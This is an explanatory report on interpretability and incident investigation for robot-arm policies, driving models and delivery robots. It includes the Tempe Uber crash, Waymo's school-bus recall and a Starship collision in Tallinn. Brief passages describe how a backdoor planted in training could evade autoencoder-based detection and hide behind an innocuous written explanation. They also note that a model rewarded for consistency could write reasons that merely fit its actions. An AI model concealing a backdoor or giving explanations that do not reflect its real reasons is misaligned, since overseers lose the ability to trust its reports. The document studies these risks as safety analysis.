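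Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this without an autoencoder. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed list of numbers to the running calculation, and the researchers matched each list to the words it most resembles. They picked groups of 10 or 20 neurons associated with words such as "fast", "slow" or "up", and held them at a constant strength while the robot worked. In ten simulated tasks, OpenVLA's arm moved on average 28% further with the "fast" neurons switched on than with the "slow" ones. The effect ranged from about zero to 1.4 standard deviations.

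They also trained the policy π0-FAST to control a real UR5 arm. In one task, the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket ten times for each setting. Switching on the "low" neurons gave the lowest paths, but switching on the "high" neurons made little difference. In the speed test, the "slow" setting produced the slowest commands, and "fast" again made little difference. But the arm carried out only the unsteered commands in that test, while the computer calculated the steered ones in parallel. The physical tests therefore confirmed only one prediction, that the "low" neurons would lower the arm's path. The training demonstrations had included both high and low carries, so the neurons may have been selecting a movement the policy had already learned.

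Grant and colleagues changed far more at once by recording a policy's internal values during one task and writing them over the values in the same layers while the arm faced a different scene and instruction. In simulation, π0.5's movements then resembled the recorded task more than the requested one 99.6% of the time. The figure was 96.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, 57% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. These percentages exclude moments when the movements were too alike to tell apart.

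The same method worked on a real UR10e arm controlled by π0.5. When the arm was told to put a plush toy in a bowl but given the recorded values for stacking blocks, it went for the blocks in 26 of 26 trials. In the reverse case, it went for the toy in 18 of 26. It did the wrong task in none of 49 trials without the recorded values, and in one of 48 with random values of the same strength. This is the clearest result from a physical arm because the recorded values usually produced the predicted action and the controls rarely did.

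The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper on empty air or on whatever block was there. The injected values evidently contained a location rather than a general idea of picking something up. But without the injection, the arm reached for the object in its new place, so this experiment doesn't show that π0.5 normally ignores its cameras.

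Jin and colleagues looked for individual features with an identifiable function. Their software finds key moments in the arm's path, such as grasping and releasing, and groups them into recurring events. It then ranks the autoencoder's features by how sharply their activity changes at those events. The researchers switched off the top-ranked features one at a time and compared the results with those from switching off randomly chosen features.

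| Part of the policy | Success, no change | One event-ranked feature off | One random feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 89.3% |

The ranking found features that matter in OpenVLA, but it worked less well for π0.5. Switching off one feature in π0.5's vision-language part hardly changed anything, while almost any highly active feature was essential in the action expert, which generates the movements. An engineer learns little about what a feature represents from seeing the arm collapse when that feature is removed. The features also weren't specific to a task, since switching them off harmed other tasks about as much as the one they were chosen for.

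Strengthening a feature was sometimes more informative. Two features in the action expert, when strengthened, made the robot arm lift a bowl 6 or 7 centimetres higher, and the arm still succeeded in all 50 trials. One of the two features came from the random sample, so the ranking identified only the other.

Researchers told a real robot arm to approach red or yellow chips. Changing the strength of selected features altered how close the arm came to the right colour, but did not give them reliable control over which colour it approached. They kept the changes small for safety, because strong ones can cause large, sudden movements.

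### When a driving model writes its reasons

Some driving models write reasoning traces, such as a sentence about slowing down for a pedestrian, which are the easiest kind of explanation to read. These models take in camera images, the car's recent motion and a prompt, then generate the text before the path.

*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how text can influence the path in NVIDIA's Alpamayo. The part that generates the path starts from random noise and refines it step by step. At every layer, it can use the stored values for the images, the car's motion, the prompt and the sentence. The sentence can therefore influence the path, but the images can also influence it directly. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that in some other designs, the path doesn't depend on the written text.

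Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained models on about 50,000 samples of real driving, with different inputs or outputs left out. Leaving out the written reasoning barely changed the planning scores, but leaving out the car's speed, past positions and route lowered them sharply. One model with neither images nor written reasoning matched or beat the full version, much like the blind planner in the section on testing. Because the models were trained separately, the comparison shows that a model can learn to plan without writing reasons, but not whether a model that writes them uses them.

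*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the reasoning text of four trained models affects the paths they generate. The researchers deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler, or changed the decision in it, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and then had each model generate a new path. Because any new wording can shift a path slightly, they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase. The table gives the average shift in metres, with the effect of blanking the cameras for comparison.

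| Model and data set | Text deleted | Filler text | Decision changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on having some text than on its content. Changing the decision in ORION's text moved the path no more than a paraphrase did. By contrast, changing the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's text had an effect, but deleting the text had almost none.

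Manalu and colleagues call the connection weak even in Alpamayo 1.5, because the effect is only 19% as large as that of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, because a car without cameras has almost no information to drive by. At the end of the path, the shift averaged 2.1 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane.

They also removed objects from the images. If the text named a stopped truck as the reason for a manoeuvre, for example, they erased the truck and its shadow from every frame and ran the model again. In more than 400 cases across three models, the new text never referred to the missing object as if it were still there, so the text responds to what the cameras show. But the path did not always match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 changed its stated plan from nudging right to nudging left, but its path barely changed. The paper gives no rate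 for such mismatches.

For the third comparison, which needed no editing, the researchers took scenes whose text included a planned move to the left or right and checked on which side the path ended. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes on one data set and 66 of 74 on the other. Alpamayo 1.5 matched in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, no better than chance. The measure may undercount matches for small movements, because a car that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up further right. Even so, a reader could not infer from "nudge left" in an Alpamayo log where the car was heading.

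### Evidence that the text can control the car

*VLADriveBench* (2026) found a much stronger effect in closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator. On an empty city road, the researchers inserted text about a car that wasn't there. After 5.9 seconds, Alpamayo 1.5 had travelled 20 metres less than without the text, a gap of about a third of the route. On an empty suburban road, it tended to get stuck while its own text mentioned imaginary speed bumps and animals. When the researchers inserted text about accelerating instead, it finished the route in every trial. In Alpamayo-R1, the effects were three to five times weaker.

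Changing the text here changed the driving as predicted, so the text passes the test, at least for speed and in simulation. The imaginary speed bumps were a mistake, like CW-Net's phantom vehicle, but they appear to have been the real reason the car stopped.

The strength of the effect seems to depend on the scene. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasons with contradictory ones in a single scene, and the path stayed the same. One scene is weak evidence, but a plausible explanation for the difference is that the images of an empty road give little basis for choosing one speed over another, so the text has more influence. The robot-arm policy OpenVLA-OFT likewise needed its instruction mainly when the scene allowed more than one goal.

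A model that answers questions about a scene well still needs this kind of test. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models 7,285 questions about which objects affected a car's behaviour and what would happen if those objects changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Across the models, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with the quality of the predicted path (−0.1), but with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

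### Training the text and the path to agree

Developers have tried to close the gap by rewarding agreement during training. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a reward with three parts, for the quality of the reasoning, the consistency between reasoning and action, and the quality of the path. Another model grades the reasoning by comparing it with a reference answer. *WorkDrive* (2026), a system for roadworks, uses a simpler formula:

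reward = format score × consistency score

The format score checks that the output has the right structure. The consistency score compares the model's stated manoeuvre with the direction its path curves. Because the scores are multiplied, a well-written explanation that contradicts the path gets a low or zero total score.

A model can earn this reward by making the path follow the text, or by working out the path internally and writing text to match. Both give perfect agreement, but the text determines the path only in the first case. To tell which a model does, developers still have to edit the text after training and check whether the path changes.

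Comparing the two Alpamayo models gives a rough indication of what reinforcement learning changes, because Manalu and colleagues say the models share a design and only version 1.5 had this additional training. All three ways of changing the decision in the text clearly affected version 1.5's path, but only one clearly affected R1's. Yet the two models were about equally bad at moving in the direction stated in their text. The extra training may have made the path more sensitive to the text without making the text a reliable description of the path.

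*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking whether the text and the path agree while the car drives, and provides 150 pairs of texts and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 for testing such checks. A mismatch would be a useful warning, but a matching text could still have been written to fit the path.

Some developers are moving away from readable reasoning. *LaST-VLA* (2026) cites earlier findings that written reasoning sometimes makes planning worse, and has the model reason in lists of numbers instead. If that approach becomes standard, engineers will again have to interpret the model's internal values.

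### Have these methods found anything new?

So far, these methods have mostly explained faults that people already knew about. Grant and colleagues present their injection experiments as an explanation for weaknesses that robot-arm benchmarks had already measured. Manalu and colleagues did find a mismatch in Alpamayo, but it concerned the explanations and came from recorded scenes.

CW-Net's road test comes closest to revealing an unknown fault in a moving vehicle. A low cyclist reading made the driver suspicious, and later analysis found that the planner lacked the inputs it needed to account for cyclists. None of the studies in this section reports finding a backdoor. The detectors described in the section on tampering read internal activity, but they caught triggers that researchers had planted.

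Searching for an unknown fault takes far more work than confirming a suspected one. Jin and colleagues' autoencoder for OpenVLA's last layer has 32,768 features, of which about 2,600 were ever active. Testing each active feature by switching it off for 100 simulated runs would take about 260,000 runs for that layer alone.

A backdoor would probably not appear among the features an autoencoder finds. An autoencoder learns to rebuild the values it receives, and recordings of ordinary work don't contain the trigger, so training doesn't push it to form a feature for the trigger. An engineer could switch off every feature it learned without affecting the backdoor. The network's written explanations are no safer, because an attacker who controls the training can pair the tampered path with an ordinary sentence about keeping to the lane.

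## Road vehicles: what could be established after failures

Researchers in a laboratory can rerun a network and edit the scene as often as they like, but crash investigators start with what the vehicle recorded and what its maker hands over. Three American cases show how much investigators can establish from this evidence. For each case, this section describes what happened, what the logs showed, what cause investigators established, and whether the repair worked.

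### Tempe: a log that investigators could follow

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 miles per hour while a woman pushed her bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

Uber gave investigators a summary of the car's data and a playback of its sensor readings. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* uses these to reconstruct how the software classified the woman. A shortened version follows.

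| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to her | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
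| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle in a lane, for instance, the goal was to continue along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the past positions and usually predicted that the woman would stay where she was. When the class stayed the same for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the lane. Neither prediction included her crossing the road. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved more than five metres sideways between the first lidar detection and the emergency, but the software kept discarding the positions that would have shown this.

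The log also shows why the car hardly braked. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, and the rate at which braking could increase at 5 metres per second cubed. If a situation required more, the software held back braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent stops. If the car still could not avoid the collision within the limits after that second, the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown.

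The logged speeds can be used to estimate how much the one-second pause mattered. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. Under Uber's limits, the brakes needed more than a second to reach full strength, so braking at once would have lowered the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 miles per hour. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been between 20 and 25 miles per hour. The pause did less harm than the late recognition and the slow build-up of the brakes.

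*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) attributes the crash mostly to people. Investigators found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of its drivers, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing as contributing factors. They also criticised Uber for switching off Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it.

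Investigators did not identify a learned component as the cause. The automation report does not state whether a neural network assigned the classes or why "vehicle" became "other" and then "bicycle". Investigators could, however, explain what the software did with each class after assigning it.

Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes, removed the one-second pause and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It then ran the crash recordings through a version from September 2018. According to Uber, that version recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is good evidence that the new software handles that recording, but it comes from the company, and the version contained other changes. When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more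 than 25 miles per hour, so those tests give little evidence of how the software would perform on a dark road at 45 miles per hour.

### What an end-to-end car would have recorded

An end-to-end car with the same view of the street would not have needed to produce most of that table, because its network need not assign classes or goals, keep a list of past positions, or forecast a separate path for each road user. Its log might contain only the images, the car's speed, the planned path and the brake commands. Investigators would have seen that the car kept going towards a woman in plain view, but no log entry would have shown that it had lost the information about where she came from.

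Investigators could still replay the recording through the network, but an exact replay requires more than a crash video. They would need the weights of the version that was driving and every input it used, including earlier ones, which for Tesla reportedly go back 30 seconds. If the network starts its path from random noise, as NVIDIA's Alpamayo does, they would also need the random numbers. They could then remove the bicycle from the images, or move the woman to a crosswalk, and see whether the car would have braked.

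Such tests can show that the bicycle mattered. But to discover that the network made poor use of her earlier positions, someone would first have to suspect it and then design a test for it, such as shuffling or deleting the earlier frames. Investigators in Tempe didn't need such a test, because they could read the pattern in a written record.

A maker can also have such a system output a list of objects, as Waymo does, but a correct entry for the woman would not prove that the planner had used it.

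### Waymo and the stopped school buses

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front and along its left side while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, NHTSA, 2025). Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

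Reports from Austin soon supported this. Austin's school district counted 19 violations. In one of them, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), which Waymo filed with the regulator on 10 December, gives the company's explanation. Waymo's software had long included features to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August, which Waymo rolled out widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

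The older features had apparently caused no such trouble until the predictions they used changed. Waymo could infer little from correct stops in July about how its cars would behave in September, even though nobody had set out to change how they treated school buses.

Waymo installed a software repair in its cars from 5 to 17 November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. The recall that followed in December covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

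According to School Bus Fleet, five of the 19 violations the school district had counted came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo tried to reassure it. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update. But in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), a district spokesman said a 20th citation was dated 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended. The district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while students were boarding and leaving buses, and he said the company refused.

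Two more incidents followed in Austin, on 12 and 14 January 2026. The first was the one in which a remote agent wrongly answered the car's query about the bus. The NTSB is still investigating both, and its March 2026 preliminary account gives no probable cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a repair was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the repair was supposedly complete, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

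### Did Waymo's repair fail?

Both statements can be true. The later incidents could all have happened between November and March, until further updates stopped them. But a car can also pass a school bus without anyone issuing a citation. The first event listed in Waymo's recall report drew no citation, and the company found it through its own monitoring. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses run.

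The repair could still have reduced the rate of incidents, even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the repair was almost a year. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the next nine months of school (invented numbers). Most would have happened after the repair, yet the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to about 3. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the actual total is not public. Outsiders would also need to know how often the cars met a stopped bus. Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted by Education Week (2026), put school bus encounters at "thousands" a week, which is too vague to give a rate.

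The repair may also have fixed the fault Waymo described but left others in place. In its recall report, Waymo attributed only 12 citations to that fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. If the Austin district counted citations in the same way, at least eight of its 20 were not among those 12. The incident of 12 January, in which a remote agent gave a wrong answer, also followed a different sequence from the one in the recall report, though the two failures would have looked alike to a bystander.

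Waymo has not publicly identified a learned component as the cause. It left the form's cause field blank and mentioned a changed "method for predicting" without saying whether that method was a neural network. It probably was, given how Waymo describes its driving software elsewhere. But the judgement that a car should move out of the way of a bus could just as well have come from a written rule acting on a bad prediction.

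### Tesla at red lights

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise, and Tesla classes it as partial automation. The company's head of AI describes the network as trained end to end, from camera input to controls.

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation titled *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, covering an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles (NHTSA, 2025). The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Carrier Management (2025). In six of the reports, a Tesla entered an intersection on a red light and hit or was hit by another vehicle. At least some of these cars had first come to a complete stop, according to the agency's summary, reproduced in Center for Auto Safety's *2026 Tesla Model 3*.

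A car that stops at a red light and then drives off could have misread the signal, read it correctly but followed another lane's green arrow, or copied a habit from human drivers, such as moving when the car alongside moves. NHTSA's summary does not identify the cause. A modular car's log would normally include the traffic-light state the software detected, so investigators could easily check whether it misread the signal. In its December 2025 *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, NHTSA told Tesla it would assess whether FSD can "accurately detect and appropriately respond to" signals and signs (NHTSA, 2025). An end-to-end network need not have separate stages for detecting and responding, so Tesla may have no record that would let NHTSA assess the two separately.

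The most promising case to investigate was an intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where the failure happened more than once. When a failure is repeatable, an engineer can change one thing at a time, for example by covering a neighbouring signal or returning after dark, and see when the car stops making the mistake. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there, but its summary does not describe what Tesla did. If Tesla corrected something specific to that place, such as map data, the same fault could remain at every other intersection with a similar layout. If it retrained the network, the change could have improved or worsened the car's behaviour at all of them.

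No cause had been made public a year later, as far as press accounts show. In October 2026, UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026) still mentioned the red-light investigation without reporting a finding, a recall or a closure, so it was probably still open. NHTSA has upgraded a different FSD investigation, into crashes in glare, dust and other poor visibility, to an engineering analysis. According to NHTSA's summary of that investigation, in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect that its cameras had a poor view, or gave no warning until just before impact. The summary describes what the system did but does not name a learned component as the cause.

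### What the companies could answer

| | Uber, Tempe | Waymo, school buses | Tesla, red lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision records made public | Object classes and predicted paths | Company's description, and one exchange with a remote agent | None in NHTSA's summary |
| Published cause | Distracted driver, with Uber's safety management contributing | Car wrongly judged that it was blocking a priority vehicle; later incidents unexplained | None reported |
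| Learned component identified as the cause | No | No | No |
| Public evidence about the repair | Uber's own simulation | Most incidents NHTSA identified came after it | Unspecified action at one intersection |

Neural networks are only part of the reason for the gaps in the last two columns. Waymo's engineers know whether the prediction method was learned and how many stopped buses their cars have met, and Tesla's engineers know what they changed in Joppa. The public lacks these facts because the companies or the regulator have not released them.

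NHTSA can demand such facts. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (NHTSA, 2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December, it asked for the software version in each incident, the number of stopped school buses each car had encountered, and video from at least 30 seconds before each violation, alongside the car's planned paths and the predicted paths of other road users. A company that does not answer fully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day. The recall report and the Reuters account of the new query do not reveal what Waymo's recordings showed, so the regulator may know much more than the public.

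In the same letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for a brief explanation of each decision, and for extra views of "perception, planning, or other elements" wherever the behaviour was "not fully interpretable" from the video. Such a view might be enough to explain a modular system's behaviour, but with a learned predictor it could show that the car expected the bus to pull away without showing what in the scene produced that expectation. Waymo might then write a plausible explanation in good faith and be wrong. To check it, the regulator would have to ask for a rerun of the recording with the supposed cause removed.

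### Why retraining is harder to check than a new rule

Uber's repair for lost positions was to keep an object's history when its class changes. An engineer can read the new code, replay the Tempe recording and confirm that the positions are kept through every change of class. The engineer can also see which other parts of the program use those positions, and test them. These checks establish that one specific fault is gone, though they don't prove that the car is safe.

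If the fault is instead in a neural network, the maker may retrain it on recordings of the failures, and no line of code will contain the correction. If the new network stops for the bus in those same recordings, that is only weak evidence that the fault is fixed, because the network was trained on them and may have learned little more than those particular streets. Testing it on incidents kept out of the training data gives better evidence. But the retraining may still have made the car worse in other situations, as happened with the robot arm retrained for moved cameras.

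The remaining evidence has to come from counting violations. Suppose cars passed one stopped bus in 1,000 before a repair (an invented rate), and the maker wanted to show that the new rate was below one in 10,000. The 3/n rule would require about 30,000 encounters without a violation. At 3,000 encounters a week, that would take ten weeks of term time, with no further change to the network. The 12 days Waymo spent rolling out its update and the two weeks before Austin's 20th citation were far too short. A single violation in that time would disprove a claim that the fault was gone, but Waymo claimed that its cars did better than people, which one violation would not disprove.

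Waymo has not disclosed whether it retrained a network, changed a rule or did both. According to its recall report, the updated software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. That sounds like a rule, and if it is one, engineers can check it much as Uber's engineers could check theirs. But the same release also made other changes to the cars' behavior around stopped school buses, so even a clear drop in violations would not show which change had worked.

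A rule like "Stay put while the stop arm is out" also works only if the software receives correct information about the arm. In January, two months after the update, the car in Austin still sent a remote agent a question about the bus's signals. If a network supplies that information, engineers can verify the rule by reading it, but they still have to check the network's output over many encounters with buses to learn how often it is right.

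## Delivery robots, drones and robot arms: how the risks differ

A delivery robot at a crossing, like a Waymo car behind a school bus, can follow the rule only if its software reads the signal correctly. On 26 October 2026, a robot operated by Starship Technologies drove onto a crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, while the light was red. A city bus braked to avoid it, and up to nine passengers were injured.

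### The collision in Tallinn

*Pakirobot põhjustas vigastatutega liiklusõnnetuse*, the first report by the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, places the collision at the corner of Luise and Tehnika streets at about six in the evening. It was dark, and it was rush hour. TLT, the city's bus company, said the driver and other road users had noticed the robot approaching. The driver braked sharply and standing passengers fell, but the bus still hit the robot. The impact threw it across the road, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Lieferroboter baut Unfall mit Bus und fährt weiter* (2026).

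The driver asked whether anyone needed an ambulance. Nobody did, so he and the control centre agreed that the bus should continue its route. ERR's *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety* reports that a passenger later complained to TLT about their health, and that the company filed a police report. TLT gave the figure of nine. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, classes the injuries as minor.

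Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, said darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system, according to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*. From the robot's position, the pedestrian signal also lined up with the one for vehicles. Software that reads traffic lights has to find the lamps in the image, work out which signal applies to the robot, and identify its colour. A bright billboard makes the lamps harder to find, and aligned signals make it easier to choose the wrong one. If the vehicle signal was green, the software could have identified its colour correctly and still sent the robot into the road.

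The same article says the robot's light sensor did not work properly, which suggests a broken part. But an earlier Spanish version, El Cronista's *Un robot de reparto cruzó en rojo, chocó y huyó*, says its light *sensitivity* failed, which could equally mean a camera setting or a software threshold. Aaviksoo told ERR that the improvements would be mainly to software, which fits the Spanish wording better, although engineers can sometimes use software to compensate for a weak sensor.

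Aaviksoo also said that the robot may have crossed partly because no vehicles were approaching, yet a bus was about to hit it. The bus may have been too far away when the robot set off, or the software may have failed to detect it or misjudged its path. Estonian rules require a delivery robot to make sure that a crossing is safe and to give way where it must, so a misread signal explains only part of the failure.

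It is not clear from the published explanations whether a neural network was used to read the signal. Engineers usually use one for this, so a learned component was probably involved, but nobody has publicly established that it caused the collision. Starship promised to share the results of its internal investigation with the police and the public. In late November 2026, The Machine Record still listed only press reports for the case, and no regulator or court documents.

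Starship meanwhile routed its robots away from the junction. That prevents a repeat there, but other crossings could also have a lit billboard behind aligned signals.

### Did the robot leave the scene?

Loštšin (2026) reported in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* that the robot had left before the police arrived. TLT board member Andrei Novikov said it "fled, if you can put it that way", and a TLT spokesperson said that leaving without carrying out legal duties could be an offence.

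Aaviksoo disputed this account. He told ERR that the robot had contacted Starship's support team, whose job was to move it out of the road, and had then waited by the kerb. He said it stayed at the scene for about ten minutes. Starship considered the matter clear because the bus had driven off and the company's staff had detected no police or rescue vehicles.

The robot could have waited for ten minutes and still left before the police came, so both sides could be right. Whether Starship did what the law required depends more on what its staff could see. Maria Pashkevich of Estonia's Transport Administration said the operator must make sure the robot stops and poses no further danger, and must notify the emergency centre if somebody has been hurt and the operator can recognise this, for example through a camera.

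In Tallinn the injured people were inside the bus, so a remote operator looking through the robot's cameras would probably have seen only the outside of the bus in the dark before it drove away. The duty to report is much easier to carry out when the robot itself has knocked somebody down.

### What 4,000 earlier crossings prove

Aaviksoo defended Starship by saying its robots had successfully passed this junction more than 4,000 times. He also said they had made 11 million autonomous deliveries and travelled 24 million kilometres in seven countries, according to Rhein-Zeitung.

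By the 3/n rule, 4,000 crossings without a failure would give a 95% upper bound of

3 / 4,000 = 0.00075, or about 1 in 1,300 per crossing

At that rate, a robot making 20 such crossings a day would fail about once every two months. The real rate may be far lower, but the record for this junction can't show that. Counting the collision raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the bound to about 1 in 840.

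Most of the 4,000 crossings may also have happened in easier conditions. If the robots made 1,000 of them after dark with the billboard lit (an invented figure), the bound for those conditions would be only about 1 in 330, even with no failures. Software updates during the period would weaken the evidence further. The claim also depends on how Starship defines success. If a robot crossed safely on red because no vehicle was near, the company might have counted that as a success unless it checked the signal against the video.

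A delivery robot hit a bus in Tallinn in April 2020. In Rus.Postimees' *Невозможное возможно?*, the bus driver said the robot was waiting on the pavement as he turned right, then drove into the side of the bus when about a third of it had passed. He said a company representative insisted this couldn't happen, but accepted it after watching the recording. Nobody was hurt, and both vehicles were only scratched. The article does not identify the faulty component, and the driver's account does not mention a misread signal, so a better traffic-light detector might have made no difference.

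### How little energy a pavement robot carries

A moving object's kinetic energy is ½mv², where *m* is its mass in kilograms and *v* its speed in metres per second. Starship's robot weighs about 35 kilograms empty, carries up to 15 kilograms and travels at up to 6 km/h, or 1.67 metres per second. A Jaguar I-Pace, a car that Waymo has used widely, weighs about 2,200 kilograms. At 36 km/h, the speed of the car in the first section's example, the comparison is

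full robot: ½ × 50 × 1.67² ≈ 70 joules
car: ½ × 2,200 × 10² = 110,000 joules

The car has about 1,600 times as much kinetic energy. It is 44 times as heavy and six times as fast, and because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, the difference in speed adds a factor of 36.

Seventy joules is roughly the energy of a seven-kilogram bowling ball dropped from one metre, enough to hurt someone's leg or knock a person off balance. AI Incident Database's *Starship Technologies* lists a September 2023 case in which a robot reportedly reversed into an Arizona State University employee, knocked her down, and moved towards her again while she was on the ground. According to a police report obtained by 404 Media (*Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*), a Starship employee wanted to offer her insurance information and promo codes.

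*Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) mentions a lawsuit by a 73-year-old woman in Arizona who alleges that a Starship robot pushed her over and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. The two accounts are similar enough that they may describe the same event, so counting them separately could count one injury twice. Neither account identifies a faulty learned component.

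Pavement robots also hit stationary objects. In March 2026, delivery robots in Chicago hit bus shelters twice. A robot could hit a shelter because its cameras missed a glass panel, because it misjudged its own position, or because its brakes or steering failed. The collision would look the same to a bystander in each case, but only the first cause would suggest a fault in perception, the part of the system most likely to use a learned component.

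### Why the passengers fell

The energy that hurt the passengers in Tallinn came from the motion of the bus, not from the robot. Suppose the bus braked at 4 metres per second squared (an invented figure). An unrestrained passenger would keep moving forwards as the bus slowed. After 0.7 seconds, they would have moved about a metre towards the front of the bus and would be travelling at 2.8 metres per second relative to it. For someone weighing 70 kilograms, that is about 270 joules, nearly four times the robot's energy, before adding the energy of the fall to the floor.

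The passengers could have been hurt even if the bus had stopped before hitting the robot. A lighter robot would not have helped them, because the driver braked for an object in the road and had little time to identify it. Novikov said he did not know whether the driver could tell the robot from an animal or a cyclist.

If the driver had known the object was an unoccupied machine, braking gently and hitting it might have been safer for everyone. According to ERR's *Starship plaanib pakirobotite ohutuse parandamiseks tarkvaramuudatusi*, Novikov judged from the video that the driver could have braked harder, but believed this would have had much worse consequences.

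A maker that measures only how hard its robot can hit a person will miss part of the danger. The robot can also make a cyclist swerve or a car stop suddenly, and the harm then depends on the speed and mass of the other vehicle. A low top speed can add to this risk because the robot spends longer in the road. At 6 km/h, it takes about six seconds to cross a street 10 metres wide.

Stopping is usually a good response to trouble on the pavement, but it can be a bad one on a crossing. In 2022, a freight train in Oregon ran over a Starship robot that had reportedly become stranded on the tracks, according to the AI Incident Database. The robot's own motion no longer endangered anyone, but a heavier obstacle or a train full of standing passengers could have made the outcome much worse.

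### Drones cannot switch off in the air

A ground robot can stand still by the kerb, but a delivery drone has no equally safe way to stop. It falls if it turns off its motors, can hover only until its battery runs low, and needs clear ground to land.

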